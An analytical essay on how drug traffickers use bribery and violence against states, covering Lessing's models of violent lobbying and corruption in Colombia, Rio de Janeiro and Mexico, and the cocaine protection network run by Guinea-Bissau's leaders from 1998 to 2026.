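| Hiding | Illicit lobbying: Cali offered money to presidential candidates | Ordinary corruption: Cali bribed judges |
| Fighting | Violent lobbying: Medellín used bombs and kidnappings to end extradition | Violent corruption: Medellín offered officials a bribe or a bullet |

"We don't kill judges, we buy them," said Gilberto Rodríguez Orejuela, one of the brothers who led the Cali cartel. In 1994 the cartel offered large donations to both main presidential candidates, hoping for an amnesty. Only Samper accepted, and Gilberto's brother Miguel declared, "We've already got ourselves a president." Hiding had protected the brothers from the kind of manhunt that killed Escobar, but a president they had bought could not protect them once the payments became public. As Lessing describes it, the scandal forced Samper to turn on the cartel. Both brothers eventually went to prison and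 were then extradited.

A cartel can easily combine lobbying with corruption, but combining fighting with hiding is much harder, because a group that has bombed a newspaper cannot go back to being unknown. Escobar used violence for both lobbying and corruption. Lessing interviewed a former Colombian prosecutor who, soon after taking on the case of a Medellín trafficker, received a call offering him "money or bullets, your choice; there's plenty of each to go around." The caller wanted the prosecutor to drop that case, not to change the law.

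In the second kind of violence, violent corruption, traffickers threaten police, judges and other enforcers to make them take bribes, or settle for smaller ones. Lessing considers it more common than violent lobbying because it requires little more than guns and officials who take bribes.

### The price of a frightened official

Many models of political influence treat it as an auction in which interest groups bid for favours with bribes or campaign money. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, add threats. In their model an official earns a wage *w*. A group offers a bribe *b* and threatens a punishment *p* if the official refuses. Taking the bribe costs the official *c*, which covers guilt, the trouble of keeping the deal secret and the risk of getting caught. The official accepts if

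*w* + *b* − *c* ≥ *w* − *p*

The wage appears on both sides and cancels, leaving *b* ≥ *c* − *p*. Each unit of credible threat therefore reduces the required bribe by one unit. The group has no reason to pay more than it must, so its best bribe and threat add up to the official's cost, *b*\* + *p*\* = *c*. It uses some of each because a very small bribe or threat costs almost nothing to deliver, while larger ones become steadily more expensive.

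Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official counts the risk of being punished for taking a bribe as a loss of 100. Without a threat, he needs a bribe of at least 100. If a threat means that refusing carries an expected loss of 80, perhaps a one-in-ten chance of an injury he counts as a loss of 800, he will accept 20. Whether he takes that bribe or refuses it, he is 80 worse off than if nobody had approached him.

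The example also shows why higher pay may not help. If the official keeps his wage whichever choice he makes, a pay rise does not affect his choice. A rise would help if he lost his job when caught. Colombian court employees seem to have understood this when they went on strike in 1989. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, they asked for bulletproof vests and armoured cars rather than more money.

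Threats and bribery increase together in this model. A threat lowers the bribe an official will accept, so groups that could not otherwise have afforded corrupt favours start buying them. This contradicts the common assumption that cartels substitute bribes for violence. Threats also give able people less reason to seek public office.

The group's expected profit explains why threats are such good value. Let *π* be what the favour is worth to the group and *γ* the chance that the official is able to accept. The group then expects

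*γ* × (*π* − cost of the bribe) − (1 − *γ*) × (cost of the punishment)

A trafficking group pays a bribe only if the official accepts it, and has to carry out its threat only if he refuses. Where almost every official can take bribes, the group can threaten all of them and rarely has to hurt anyone. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group involved in the drug trade, demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, 222 had resigned and two had been killed.

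Lessing's criticism that the model's threats are never carried out is too strong. In the model, the group punishes officials who cannot accept a bribe, perhaps because a superior is watching them or because they are incorruptible. But every official who can take the bribe does, so negotiations in the model never break down over the price.

Lessing's other, more serious criticism is that in the model, a group that does not want to bribe anyone can stay inactive, earning nothing and suffering nothing. A real drug trafficker faces arrest and seizures whether or not he bribes anyone, so the model cannot explain how traffickers respond when the government enforces the law more harshly.

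### How a crackdown can cause more violence

In Lessing's version, the police make the demands. Harsher enforcement gives a corrupt officer more to threaten with, so he can charge more in bribes. A manager in a Rio gang told Lessing that if they paid all that the police asked, "we'd end up just working for them." The trafficker who ran Rocinha, the largest slum in Rio, said after his arrest in 2011 that he had regularly paid half his revenue in bribes. Another, in the Mexican state of Veracruz, testified to paying $2.5 million a month, about three-quarters of his revenue.

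Violence can lower the bribes traffickers pay, but it may also bring more police. Under conditional repression, enforcement falls harder on criminal groups that use violence than on those that do not. In the invented example, the threat saved the traffickers 80 in bribes. If using violence brings an extra 30 of enforcement on them, they still gain 50, before the cost of weapons. If it brings an extra 120, they lose 40 and would do better to pay the full bribe or hide. Their choice depends on the difference between how the state treats violent and peaceful traffickers, which can change even if the total amount of enforcement stays the same.

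An indiscriminate crackdown can give traffickers who used to hide two reasons to fight. If soldiers are already pursuing every trafficker as hard as they can, they can do little more when a trafficker starts shooting, so the extra penalty for violence might fall from 120 to 30. Corrupt officers can also demand larger bribes during a crackdown, so traffickers save more money by using threats to keep the price down.

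The formal model adds a condition. The officer has to name a price without knowing how much the trafficker has earned. Let *Y* be the most he could have earned, *λ* the penalty the officer expects for taking a bribe, and *φ* the harm she expects if the trafficker fights. Enforcement costs the trafficker a share *h* of his earnings if he hides and *f* if he fights. Apart from extreme cases, the officer's best demand is

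(*λ* + *hY*) / 2 from a trafficker who would hide, and

(*λ* + *fY* − *φ*) / 2 from one who would fight.

A crackdown raises both *h* and *f*, so both demands go up. Fighting lowers the demand partly because an armed trafficker can save more of his drugs and money, which makes *f* smaller than *h*, and partly because the officer fears getting hurt.

A crackdown also makes fights more frequent if the officer fears the cartel more than punishment for corruption (*φ* > *λ*). Fear normally makes her keep her demand low enough that most traffickers will pay. When harsher enforcement gives her the chance of a much larger bribe, she risks demanding more, and more traffickers refuse. This condition probably holds wherever bribery is so common that officers rarely face punishment for it.

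Lessing illustrates the switch from hiding to fighting with a simulation. At first, enforcement takes 24 percent of a trafficker's earnings if he hides and 18 percent if he fights, but weapons cost more than they would save him. After a crackdown, the shares rise to 44 and 28 percent, so he arms himself, and 30 percent of his dealings with the police end in a fight. The simulation shows only that a government's actions can make a trafficker violent without any change in his character or aims. Its figures are not estimates for any real drug market.

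In the model, severe enough repression drives traffickers back into hiding, because effective resistance is no longer worthwhile. But repression that severe may take more soldiers than a country has, or methods that a democracy should not use. A state can also stop the violence without additional force if it eases off enough on traffickers who stay peaceful, and only on them. In the model, this also ends bribery, because officers no longer have enough leverage over peaceful traffickers to make them pay.

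The reprieve has drawbacks. Peaceful traffickers keep more of their profits, corrupt police lose income and may resist the policy, and opponents accuse the government of tolerating the drug trade. It may also come too late for a cartel that has already killed policemen. If the state will pursue the cartel at full strength even after the killing stops, the cartel has no incentive to stop.

### Rio de Janeiro and Mexico

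Lessing's main evidence comes from two places where governments changed their approach. For decades, gangs that had formed in Rio's prisons controlled many of the city's favelas, or slums. Police raided the favelas with little regard for whether traffickers resisted. In 2007 the police killed a record 1,330 civilians in armed confrontations. A trafficker who expected the police to shoot him whether or not he resisted had little to lose by shooting first.

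In 2008 the state government began a programme called Pacification. It announced in advance which favela it would occupy, which gave traffickers time to flee or put away their guns. It then stationed permanent police units there to keep weapons off the streets. Drug sales continued, and the state's security secretary, José Beltrame, openly defended treating them as a lower priority. Officials had expected a bloodbath when 2,700 police and soldiers entered Alemão, the largest gang's stronghold, in November 2010, but the operation ended in a few hours with three deaths. By 2012 violence between traffickers and the state had fallen by 68 percent.

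The new police units were also better trained and less corrupt, so conditional repression was not the only change. Some observers thought the units had won over residents, but Lessing argues that traffickers stopped fighting too soon for this to be the main reason. In many favelas, the new units had not yet taken over from soldiers and elite police. An earlier project offers some support for Lessing's view. In 2001, police in a few favelas stopped pursuing traffickers who did not display weapons, sell drugs near schools or employ children. Homicides in those favelas fell to zero in the first year. After a hardline commander took over in 2003, police violence rose and the traffickers went back to fighting. This evidence is useful because the policy was introduced and then reversed, but it covers only a handful of places. The 68 percent fall covers only the first four years of Pacification,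 so it does not show whether the larger programme had a lasting effect.

Mexico changed in the opposite direction. Under one-party rule, a federal security agency protected traffickers in return for a share of their profits and punished those who broke its rules. The system was corrupt but produced little violence against the state. It weakened after the government dissolved the agency in 1985 and opposition parties began winning local and state elections. Once rival parties controlled different police forces, nobody could reliably promise leniency to peaceful traffickers or punish violent ones.

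Mexico's President Felipe Calderón sent the army against the cartels in December 2006 and insisted that he would attack all of them "without distinction". He had reason to be impartial, since many Mexicans suspected that his predecessor's troops had favoured the Sinaloa cartel. But impartiality meant that a cartel gained nothing by staying peaceful. According to *Bribes and Bullets* (Lessing, 2016), killings in fights between cartels and the state increased about tenfold over his six-year term.

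Other factors could have contributed. Violence was already rising when Calderón took office, and the cartels had built private armies to fight one another. Lessing's theory covers only violence against the state, and about 88 percent of Mexico's drug-related killings were among traffickers. He argues that if cartels had simply been defending their cocaine, attacks on the state should have risen and fallen with drug seizures, but the two were only very weakly related. He also reports that in 2011 the government quietly began concentrating on the Zetas, the most brazen cartel, and that in 2012 the Zetas played down their hostility to the state. This fits his theory, but it is one group over a short period, and the government had also captured many of the Zetas' leaders.

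### When it pays to attack the law itself

Violent lobbying is rarer because it depends on more conditions, including a policy that leaders might realistically change. International treaties and public opinion usually prevent leaders from ending drug prohibition itself. Colombia's extradition policy was more open to change, and courts and presidents kept reversing one another on it for most of a decade. In Mexico, by contrast, Calderón had tied his reputation so closely to his war on the cartels that bombs were unlikely to make him abandon it.

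Traffickers also need a way to share the expense and risk. If one cartel's bombs end extradition, every trafficker benefits, including those who paid nothing and stayed out of danger, whereas a bribe benefits only the person who pays it. Each trafficker would therefore rather leave the lobbying to others, especially if they are fighting one another. Colombia's traffickers had partly solved this problem through MAS and its shared fund. Haiti's gangs likewise formed Viv Ansanm before their 2024 offensive. In Mexico, the closest case to violent lobbying that Lessing found was La Familia Michoacana, a cartel that dominated its home state and so did not have to share the benefits with rivals. In 2009 it organised street protests and publicly demanded that federal police leave, but it misjudged how Calderón would respond.

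Jailed gang leaders in Brazil have occasionally ordered bus burnings and other attacks, often around elections, to win changes in prison policy. Voters care less about prison rules than about drug policy, so a governor can give in with less political risk. The same tactics failed to stop Pacification, Rio's favela policing program.

Finally, the traffickers have to expect that fighting now will reduce repression later. Colombia is a difficult case for this condition, because famous murders there twice led to extraditions and yet the violence continued. Lessing argues that a cartel may put up with harsh retaliation if it thinks the government will not keep it up for long. Escobar had some reason to think so, because Colombian policy had changed so often. But this argument makes the theory harder to test, because even violence that continues after a conditional crackdown can be made to fit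 by assuming that the cartel expected the crackdown to end. A researcher would need evidence of what the traffickers expected at the time, such as letters or intercepted calls.

### Why threats end in bloodshed

A threat that works does not have to be carried out, so it is not obvious why so many people died. Lessing (2017), in *Modeling Violent Corruption and Lobbying*, treats violent lobbying as a war of attrition, in which both sides suffer until one gives up. If each side knew exactly how much the other could endure, the eventual loser would concede at once. But a president does not know whether a cartel can keep up a bombing campaign for a month or for three years, and the cartel does not know how many deaths the president will accept. Neither can trust the other's claims, since both have reason to exaggerate, so they find out by fighting.

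Bribe negotiations break down for a similar reason. A trafficker who has had a bad month cannot prove it to the police, because a rich trafficker would make the same claim. If the police believed every such claim, they would never collect a large bribe, so they set a price that some traffickers will refuse.

A refusal still does not explain the shooting, because the trafficker could run away. In Lessing's model, a trafficker who has already bought enough weapons loses less by fighting than by hiding. Even if he hits no one, a burst of gunfire from a moving car can stop the police from seizing what is inside it. Both sides would be better off if he gave up his weapons and the officer asked for the same small bribe as before. But she cannot make a binding promise to keep the bribe small, and an unarmed trafficker would soon be paying more.

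Some violence has no such defensive use. Killing a judge after he has passed sentence frightens the next judge, but it does not recover any cocaine or free the prisoner. Such killings are the clearest sign that traffickers are trying to influence officials as well as protect their goods.

### What newspapers reported

Lessing worked with organisations in Colombia, Brazil and Mexico to compare violent lobbying with violent corruption. Their researchers sorted the drug violence reported in the press by type of incident. One category, terror tactics, covered bombings, arson and similar public attacks, which Lessing associates mainly with violent lobbying. Another covered violence against enforcers such as police and judges, which he associates with violent corruption.

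According to Lessing, reports of terror tactics were roughly a third as common as reports of attacks on enforcers in Mexico and Rio, but about equally common in Colombia. He would expect this difference if violent lobbying requires united traffickers and an open policy question, because Colombia had both during Escobar's campaign. Comparing the two categories within each country also avoids some of the problems with comparing totals, since newspapers in one country may print more crime stories than those in another.

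Press reports miss some kinds of incidents more than others. Newspapers almost always cover a car bomb, but a policeman who is threatened and takes a bribe is unlikely to tell a reporter. This bias probably makes terror tactics look more common than they are in all three countries. It therefore strengthens the finding that violent corruption predominates in Mexico and Rio, but it could exaggerate the role of lobbying in Colombia.

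The categories are a more serious weakness, because they record what attackers did, while the theory is about why. Lessing accepts that one attack can serve several purposes, such as intimidating both the police and a rival gang. Terror tactics in Rio include burning buses and forcing shops and schools to close, which a gang might do for reasons other than changing a law. A cartel may kill a policeman because he works for its competitors.

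Gunfights are particularly hard to classify. They made up 46 percent of the reports from Rio and 10 percent of those from Mexico. According to around half of the Rio gunfight reports, the police acted first, usually by entering a favela. The traffickers may have been punishing officers for demanding too much, or they may only have been trying to get away. Lessing concedes that it is hard to tell how much of the violence in Mexico was defensive. The press data are therefore better evidence that Colombia's traffickers used unusual methods than that bribery was behind most of the violence in Mexico and Brazil.

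## Guinea-Bissau, 1998–2026: how cocaine money bought protection from the state's leaders

Colombian traffickers were also active in Guinea-Bissau from the mid-2000s, but they had little reason to bomb or kidnap anyone there, because the people who could have stopped them were selling them protection. Mark Shaw, who studies organised crime, calls the sellers an elite protection network, a small circle of politicians, officers and go-betweens who sold traffickers safe passage and often competed for the proceeds. The network formed after the civil war of 1998–99. Its members have changed, but it has outlasted several coups, the murder of a president and an American undercover operation.

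### An elite short of money

Guinea-Bissau won independence from Portugal in 1974 after a long guerrilla war. The colonial authorities had never governed the countryside closely, and the war left the new rulers with no organised state. Their party, the PAIGC, tried and failed to control farm production, while the country ran up foreign debts importing goods for a small urban elite. Through repeated political crises, the government's reach shrank towards the capital, Bissau.

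Guinea-Bissau's leaders lived largely on money from abroad. According to GI-TOC, tax revenue has long been only about a tenth of GDP, and economic reforms in the 1980s tightened the elite's hold on cashew nuts, the main export. Because the leaders depended so little on taxes, they had much less reason to keep roads open and courts working than a government that earns more when its citizens do. They also had to satisfy an unusually large army, whose senior ranks included many veterans of the independence war.

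By the late 1990s the foreign money was drying up, and members of the elite were selling weapons to separatists in Casamance, a region of Senegal just across the border. Two army officers later told Shaw that soldiers and politicians had needed the money to pay themselves and their supporters. When the sales became public, President João Bernardo "Nino" Vieira had to accept a parliamentary inquiry, and he dismissed the head of the armed forces, General Ansumane Mané. It later emerged that Vieira himself was deeply involved in the sales. Mané refused to go, and much of the army took his side. Senegal and neighbouring Guinea sent troops to help Vieira, but he lost the 11-month civil war and fled to Portugal.

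So Bissau's government was already working poorly before cocaine arrived. Its leaders had sold another illegal commodity to stay in power and fought a war over the consequences, and they could make far more money from cocaine.

### Selling safe passage

Criminals cannot sue one another, so many pay somebody to protect their deals, and scholars of the mafia often describe selling this protection as its main business. In Shaw's account, Bissau's leaders provided a simpler service for a fee. They made sure that nobody in uniform would seize the cocaine between its arrival in the country and its departure for Europe, but they did not enforce contracts between buyers and sellers.

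Latin American traffickers supplied the cocaine but did not know whom to pay in Bissau, and a general there could not easily find a supplier in Colombia. Businessmen who had lived in Spain or Portugal and knew both traffickers and politicians brought the two sides together and handled the logistics. Ministers and the president kept the police and courts away while soldiers guarded the cocaine. Most of it arrived by sea, often through the Bijagós, an archipelago with many unwatched landing places. Some came by private plane. It stayed in storage until smugglers drove it north through Senegal or Mali, or divided it among couriers on passenger flights.

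Shaw notes that assassins killed almost every political and military leader who entered the trade, while the businessmen who acted as go-betweens survived. One likely reason is that their contacts were useful to whoever took power next.

According to GI-TOC, the traffickers had to pay so few people because cocaine is valuable, keeps well and can travel by the tonne. A single load earns enough to interest a president and can sit in a guarded warehouse until the route is clear. Illegal loggers, by contrast, work in the countryside, where they have to bribe community leaders. Ordinary Bissau-Guineans get almost nothing from cocaine except small gifts of cash, phones, T-shirts and food at election time.

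Even the leaders get only a small share of the trade's profit. Bird, Madueke and Kane (2026), in *Cocaine Markets in West Africa*, cite a deliberately conservative estimate that less than 2 percent of the profit from cocaine crossing the region stays there, though they think the true share is higher. But in a country as poor as Guinea-Bissau, a tiny fraction of the profit can pay for an election campaign or buy a battalion's loyalty.

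Much of this account rests on interviews. Shaw visited Guinea-Bissau many times between 2003 and June 2014 and interviewed more than one hundred people, including officers, judges, politicians, journalists and foreign officials. He generally required several sources for each important claim and noted where accounts conflicted. Few researchers have managed as much on such a secretive trade, but his interviewees are mostly anonymous, so nobody else can question them. Bissau is a small capital, so several of them may have heard the same story from one person, and some had rivals to discredit. GI-TOC's research draws heavily on Shaw's, and he advised on it, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Court records and seizures deserve more weight where they exist.

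### Vieira's return

In exile, Vieira renewed his contacts with Lansana Conté, the president of Guinea, who had sent him troops during the civil war. According to Shaw's sources, a businessman in Conté's circle introduced Vieira to Colombian traffickers in Conakry, Guinea's capital. Vieira needed money for a political comeback. He also needed allies in an army that had mostly fought against him.

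Drug money may have provided both. General Batista Tagme Na Waie, who had opposed Vieira in the civil war, reportedly travelled to Conakry several times to prepare Vieira's return. In October 2004, soldiers revolting over their pay killed the head of the armed forces, and Na Waie replaced him. Vieira won the presidential election of July 2005 after a lavish campaign.

The evidence that cocaine paid for the campaign is weak. GI-TOC describes the claim as a rumour, and Shaw adds "if true" when he discusses Na Waie's trips. Later events make the claim more believable. Within months, residents noticed an influx of Latin Americans, and officers and officials were driving Hummers around Bissau. Vieira had one too. People close to the trade told GI-TOC that within a year of the election three Latin American groups were operating in the country, each paying the military for protection.

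The Judicial Police, who investigate organised crime, never had more than about 15 officers and often could not afford fuel. They kept making arrests anyway. Late in 2005 a fisherman near the village of Quinhamel pulled packages of white powder out of the sea. He seasoned food with it and then tried it as fertiliser, until three men flew in and, with a military escort, tried to buy it back. That led to the first of several cases that collapsed:

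| Date | What the Judicial Police found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2005 | The three men who had come for the fisherman's cocaine, with €700,000 | The men went free within days, apparently after the presidency intervened |
| 2006 | 674 kilograms of cocaine and two men with Venezuelan passports | Soldiers came to the finance ministry to "count" the cocaine, and it disappeared |
| August 2007 | Two Colombians in a warehouse, and the whiteboard | The prosecutor used €95,000 that police had seized in the raid as bail, and the men left the country |
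| July 2008 | An executive jet at Bissau airport | Soldiers kept the police away and allegedly unloaded about 500 kilograms |

Officials later claimed to have destroyed the cocaine from 2006, but Shaw found no evidence that they had. Together, these cases are strong evidence of protection because soldiers or senior officials interfered each time, though any single case might have been the result of incompetence or one bribe.

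One corner of the whiteboard showed stick figures joined by arrows. Shaw identifies them as Vieira, Na Waie, the defence minister Helder Proença and the interior minister Baciro Dabó. He names the navy's Rear Admiral José Américo Bubo Na Tchuto as a fifth member of the group. The whiteboard is valuable evidence because it came from the people who were paying. But it cannot prove that everyone on it took money, since the traffickers might have included officials they only hoped to bribe.

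### The killings of 2009

Vieira and Na Waie were business partners with good reason to distrust each other. In January 2009, soldiers assigned to the presidential palace fired on Na Waie's car. He survived, but less than two months later a bomb under the stairs of the military headquarters killed him. Soldiers loyal to Na Waie then attacked President Vieira's house, and beat and killed him. Within four months, Dabó and Proença were also dead. Soldiers shot Dabó the day before he was due to start campaigning for president.

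No one had been held responsible for the bombing by the time Shaw finished his research. Some of his sources blamed Latin American traffickers because the device seemed too sophisticated for Bissau's army to have built. They thought the traffickers were angry that Vieira and Na Waie wanted to control the trade instead of just collecting fees. GI-TOC emphasizes lost income more. Around 2007, officers apparently began stealing cocaine from the traffickers they were supposed to protect, and the Colombians moved much of their business to neighbouring countries. The leaders then had less money to share, and tension among them grew.

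Cocaine may not have been the main cause. Vieira and Na Waie had been enemies since the civil war. The cocaine trade probably made power more valuable and quarrels more dangerous, but soldiers had already killed Na Waie's predecessor as commander in a smaller dispute over pay.

### From guards to traders

People who sell protection have a reason to take over the business they protect, because trading earns more than guarding. Their fees also give them money to build up a following. Shaw thinks this happened in Guinea-Bissau after 2009, as civilian leaders became weaker and officers took charge.

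On 1 April 2010, soldiers detained the prime minister, Carlos Gomes Júnior, and replaced the head of the armed forces with his deputy, General António Indjai. The same day they collected Na Tchuto from the UN building in Bissau. He had fled abroad after a failed coup in 2008, returned disguised as a fisherman and taken refuge with the UN, whose staff disagreed over how to justify sheltering a suspected trafficker. He soon regained his post in the navy, which had no ships. Crowds demanded Gomes's release, so the civilian government survived, but it could no longer control the army. The European Union then withdrew its mission to shrink and professionalise the security forces. Shaw regards this as a mistake, because it left fewer outsiders watching the officers.

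Two years later, in April 2012, Indjai's soldiers overthrew the government. The government had drawn up a list of 200 officers to retire, and Angola had sent 270 military advisers to help with reform. The army said the Angolans were a threat. The coup came between the two rounds of a presidential election, after Gomes had won almost half the vote in the first.

Some commentators call this the "cocaine coup". Shaw says, more cautiously, that control of trafficking was at least one of the reasons for it. This motive is hard to separate from the others, because an officer forced into retirement would have lost his salary, rank and share of the cocaine money all at once. Afterwards, witnesses told Shaw that planes carrying cocaine were landing on a tarred road near Bissau and on an airstrip that Indjai controlled.

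The clearest sign of the officers' new role is that Indjai's intermediaries asked in 2013 for a 13 percent fee in cocaine instead of cash. The network planned to sell this cocaine itself, and one intermediary offered a contact in Amsterdam. But cutting out the middlemen also exposed the officers, because they now had to negotiate with foreign traffickers themselves. They were not good at this, and some of these traffickers were working for the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

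### The American sting and its limits

The DEA's informants posed as members of the FARC. They proposed storing cocaine in Guinea-Bissau and obtaining weapons from the army in exchange. In April 2013 Na Tchuto sailed into international waters to collect a payment, and American agents arrested him. Indjai stayed ashore, reportedly because other officers persuaded him he was too senior to go. American prosecutors charged both men. Na Tchuto and two associates pleaded guilty in New York and received sentences of four to six and a half years.

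These guilty pleas are the best-documented link between the country's military and the cocaine trade. But the Americans invented the deal, so it proves that Na Tchuto and his associates were willing to traffic drugs, not that they had carried out the earlier shipments people attributed to them. Indjai has avoided trial in the United States by staying in Guinea-Bissau. A senior UN official told Shaw that the US ambassador had promised not to have Indjai arrested as long as he stayed there.

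The arrests frightened Bissau's elite, and trafficking slowed sharply for a time. Fear of arrest also put pressure on Indjai to allow elections, which took place in 2014. The new government dismissed him that September.

GI-TOC gives the sting less credit, arguing that the trade was already shrinking beforehand and that much of it moved to Guinea and Sierra Leone. Foreign donors had also cut off aid after the coup, and the price of cashew nuts collapsed in 2013, leaving Indjai's officers short of money. The army leadership unofficially gave officers logging concessions instead of pay, and timber exports to China reached 98,000 tonnes in 2014, or about 255,000 trees. The patronage system survived because its leaders could replace one illegal income with another. Men convicted in New York later became prominent in Bissau again.

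### Convictions, an acquittal and a disputed attack

From 2011 to 2018, the authorities never seized more than about 34 kilograms of cocaine in a year, and many observers concluded that traffickers had abandoned Guinea-Bissau. In March 2019, shortly before parliamentary elections, the Judicial Police found 789 kilograms in a refrigerated truck. Many people in Bissau assumed the cocaine was meant to pay for campaigning. In September the police seized almost 1.9 tonnes more. Courts handed down long sentences in both cases, and foreign governments hoped that the justice system had started to work.

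The most prominent defendant was Braima Seidi Bá, a businessman whom GI-TOC considers one of the country's main go-betweens. In March 2020 a court convicted him in his absence over the September shipment. The Supreme Court acquitted him in June 2022, largely on procedural grounds, according to Bird and colleagues. The researchers' claims about his role are therefore allegations unsupported by a conviction.

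Umaro Sissoco Embaló had become president in February 2020, about a month before the conviction, after a disputed election and with soldiers occupying government buildings. He said his inauguration had "closed a chapter" in the country's history as a cocaine hub. Seizures fell to about 7 kilograms in 2020 and 10 in 2021, but GI-TOC argues that this was because the police had stopped looking. The Judicial Police opened far fewer drug cases and investigated the president's opponents instead, and judges close to Embaló took over the Supreme Court. When the head of the Bar Association complained about political influence on the courts, Embaló ordered the association out of its headquarters within days. Cocaine was still turning up nearby. In October 2021, a vessel stopped off Dakar was carrying about two tonnes, and investigators believed it was heading for Guinea-Bissau.

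The Judicial Police seized cocaine once in this period, finding only 5 kilograms while investigating a kidnapping. The kidnappers had allegedly tortured two men over the theft of about 980 kilograms of cocaine from the house of one of them. A senior police officer was among the alleged thieves. The police concluded that the suspects had committed five kinds of crime, but prosecutors brought charges for only two. The court gave two suspended sentences and acquitted everyone else, including an army officer.

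On 1 February 2022, heavily armed men attacked the government palace, and eleven people died in five hours of gunfire. Embaló called it a failed coup and said some of the attackers were already under investigation for drug trafficking. The authorities arrested Na Tchuto. His American conviction made Embaló's claim sound plausible, but it was not evidence that he took part in the attack. Many people in Bissau doubted the official story. They asked why so few people had died, why the attackers had suddenly stopped and escaped, and why soldiers in a barracks 300 metres away had done nothing. Some suspected that the government had staged the attack to win support.

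Sources close to the investigation instead told GI-TOC that the attackers were Casamance rebels, angry that Embaló had let Senegalese troops pursue them into Guinea-Bissau. They said most of the military leadership knew of the plan and agreed not to interfere. None of these accounts has been proved. Whoever was responsible, the attack left Embaló stronger. The West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, sent troops who helped protect him from his own army, and in May he dissolved parliament, where members had opposed the deployment.

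### The argument over "narco-state"

Journalists, analysts and senior UN officials have called Guinea-Bissau a narco-state since the 2000s. Shaw accepts the term as a loose description but thinks it misrepresents what happened, because it suggests that drug barons penetrated the state's institutions at several levels. In his view, the state had few working institutions to penetrate. It had police, customs officers and magistrates in name, but they did not do those jobs systematically, and very little drug money reached them. A few leaders sold protection and kept most of the proceeds. GI-TOC adds that the label is unfair to most Bissau-Guineans, because it implies that they take part in the drug trade when they gain almost nothing from it.

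People who use the label more broadly can reasonably answer that if a president, an army chief and two ministers protect the cocaine trade, the state is serving that trade, and it matters little whether traffickers corrupted its institutions or found them already broken. Shaw's later work comes close to this view. His classification of protection economies, which GI-TOC reproduces, gives "criminal state" as the consequence when senior officials control the protection themselves. GI-TOC also points out that the state was weak at providing public services but strong at protecting illegal markets.

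The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what outsiders should do. If traffickers have captured working institutions, removing the traffickers and their allies might free those institutions. If the institutions barely exist, arrests will achieve little until somebody builds them. After the 2013 sting, the trade returned even though the officers who led it had gone, which supports Shaw's view.

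Shaw's claim that the institutions were too weak to need capturing fits later events less well. Even in 2007, somebody had to intervene to free the two Colombians. By 2019 the police and lower courts could investigate and convict major traffickers, and control of the Supreme Court and the prosecutor's office had become valuable. Embaló's government took control of both, although it may have done so mainly to protect itself from political opponents. Guinea-Bissau in the 2020s therefore looks more like a captured state than it did in the period Shaw studied.

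### A larger trade

GI-TOC's *A Murder and a Shooting* (2025) describes Guinea-Bissau's cocaine market as booming and "arguably" more profitable than ever. It bases this on seizures, prices and investment in property, but acknowledges that profits are difficult to measure. The evidence is better for the size of the trade. In September 2024 the authorities found 2.63 tonnes of cocaine on a private plane at Bissau's airport, almost as much as they seized in all of 2019. Retail prices in Bissau have been falling, which suggests that cocaine is plentiful but does not by itself show that profits have risen.

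Changes elsewhere explain much of the growth. Bird and colleagues, who draw on more than 190 interviews from 2025, point to record cocaine production in Latin America and rising demand in Europe. European authorities seized a record 424 tonnes in 2023, about twice as much as in 2019, which encouraged traffickers to avoid the direct routes. Some international analysts think roughly 30 percent of Europe's cocaine passed through West Africa in 2025, while the highest estimates in the 2000s were about a quarter. Both shares are rough, but Europe now consumes much more cocaine, so a similar share means many more tonnes.

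Guinea-Bissau is only one part of this regional trade, and perhaps no longer the most important. On 1 May 2026 Spanish police stopped a cargo ship off Western Sahara with more than 30 tonnes of cocaine on board, the largest such seizure in history according to Africa Confidential's *Record cocaine haul sets Bio’s government on collision course with the EU* (2026). The ship had sailed from Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone. GI-TOC estimates that Guinea-Bissau handles two to three tonnes a month, or 24 to 36 tonnes a year, which is about as much as this one ship was carrying. Either the country's share of the trade is now modest or the estimate is too low. *West Africa Emerging as Major Cocaine Trafficking Hub, New Survey Warns* (Addamah, 2026) reports that the average seizure on West African routes more than doubled in size between 2024 and 2025.

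Bissau's traffickers and officials still came into conflict during the boom. In July 2025 a prominent local trafficker, reportedly with help from soldiers, stole around 600 kilograms of cocaine from Colombians. One of the trafficker's men shot a Colombian in the leg. The trafficker then tried to sell the cocaine quickly, and the wholesale price in Bissau fell from at least €10,000 a kilogram to €7,000.

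That same month, fishermen found the body of Tano Bari, a member of the presidential guard. In a leaked recording, which Embaló confirmed was genuine, Bari told the president that people had been following him. Bari's brother had commanded the guard until Embaló dismissed him, and witnesses said they saw him unloading cocaine from a plane in 2023. This may point to cocaine as the motive for the murder, but nobody has shown that it was.

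GI-TOC links both incidents to the elections due that November, when politicians would need money and nobody could be sure who would hold power afterwards. It also warns that violence in Guinea-Bissau has risen when cocaine income has fallen. This warning relies heavily on the killings of 2009, and the events of July 2025 fit it only partly, because the trade as a whole was growing. But the trafficker who stole the consignment was reportedly broke, so the warning may still apply to people who lose their share of the income while the trade grows.

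### The coup of November 2025

Guinea-Bissau held general elections on 23 November 2025. Embaló and his main rival, Fernando Dias, both claimed victory. Three days later, the day before the official results were due, the army removed Embaló and stopped the electoral process. General Horta Inta-a became transitional president.

Embaló's critics claimed that he had staged the coup himself to avoid losing the election. The main argument for this is the timing, because a candidate who expected to lose would have gained from stopping the results. Later events make a lasting deal between him and the generals less likely. Embaló went into exile in Morocco and said he would run in the next election, but in October 2026 the junta barred him from returning (Sambu, 2026, *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028*). They could still have made a deal that later broke down, so the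 claim remains open.

Cocaine's role in these events is also uncertain. Bird and colleagues report that one major trafficker was widely said to be paying politicians from several parties before the vote, which would have protected his business whoever won. They say the wider claim that cocaine helped finance the presidential election is unproven. The history of the 2012 coup is not evidence that the generals had a similar motive in 2025, though it makes one easy to suspect.

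The junta promised to hand power back within a year. It first refused ECOWAS's demand for a timetable, then set elections for 6 December 2026, according to allAfrica's *Un report en cache-t-il un autre ?* (2026). Meanwhile it cracked down on political parties, according to allAfrica's *Un an après le putsch, la transition militaire s'éternise* (2026). In August 2026, voters approved a smaller parliament and a more powerful presidency in a referendum the military organised. On the first anniversary of the coup, Inta-a postponed the December vote until 26 November 2028, saying the country lacked the technical, material and financial means to hold it.

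## Haiti, 1995–2023: how armed groups outgrew the politicians who used them

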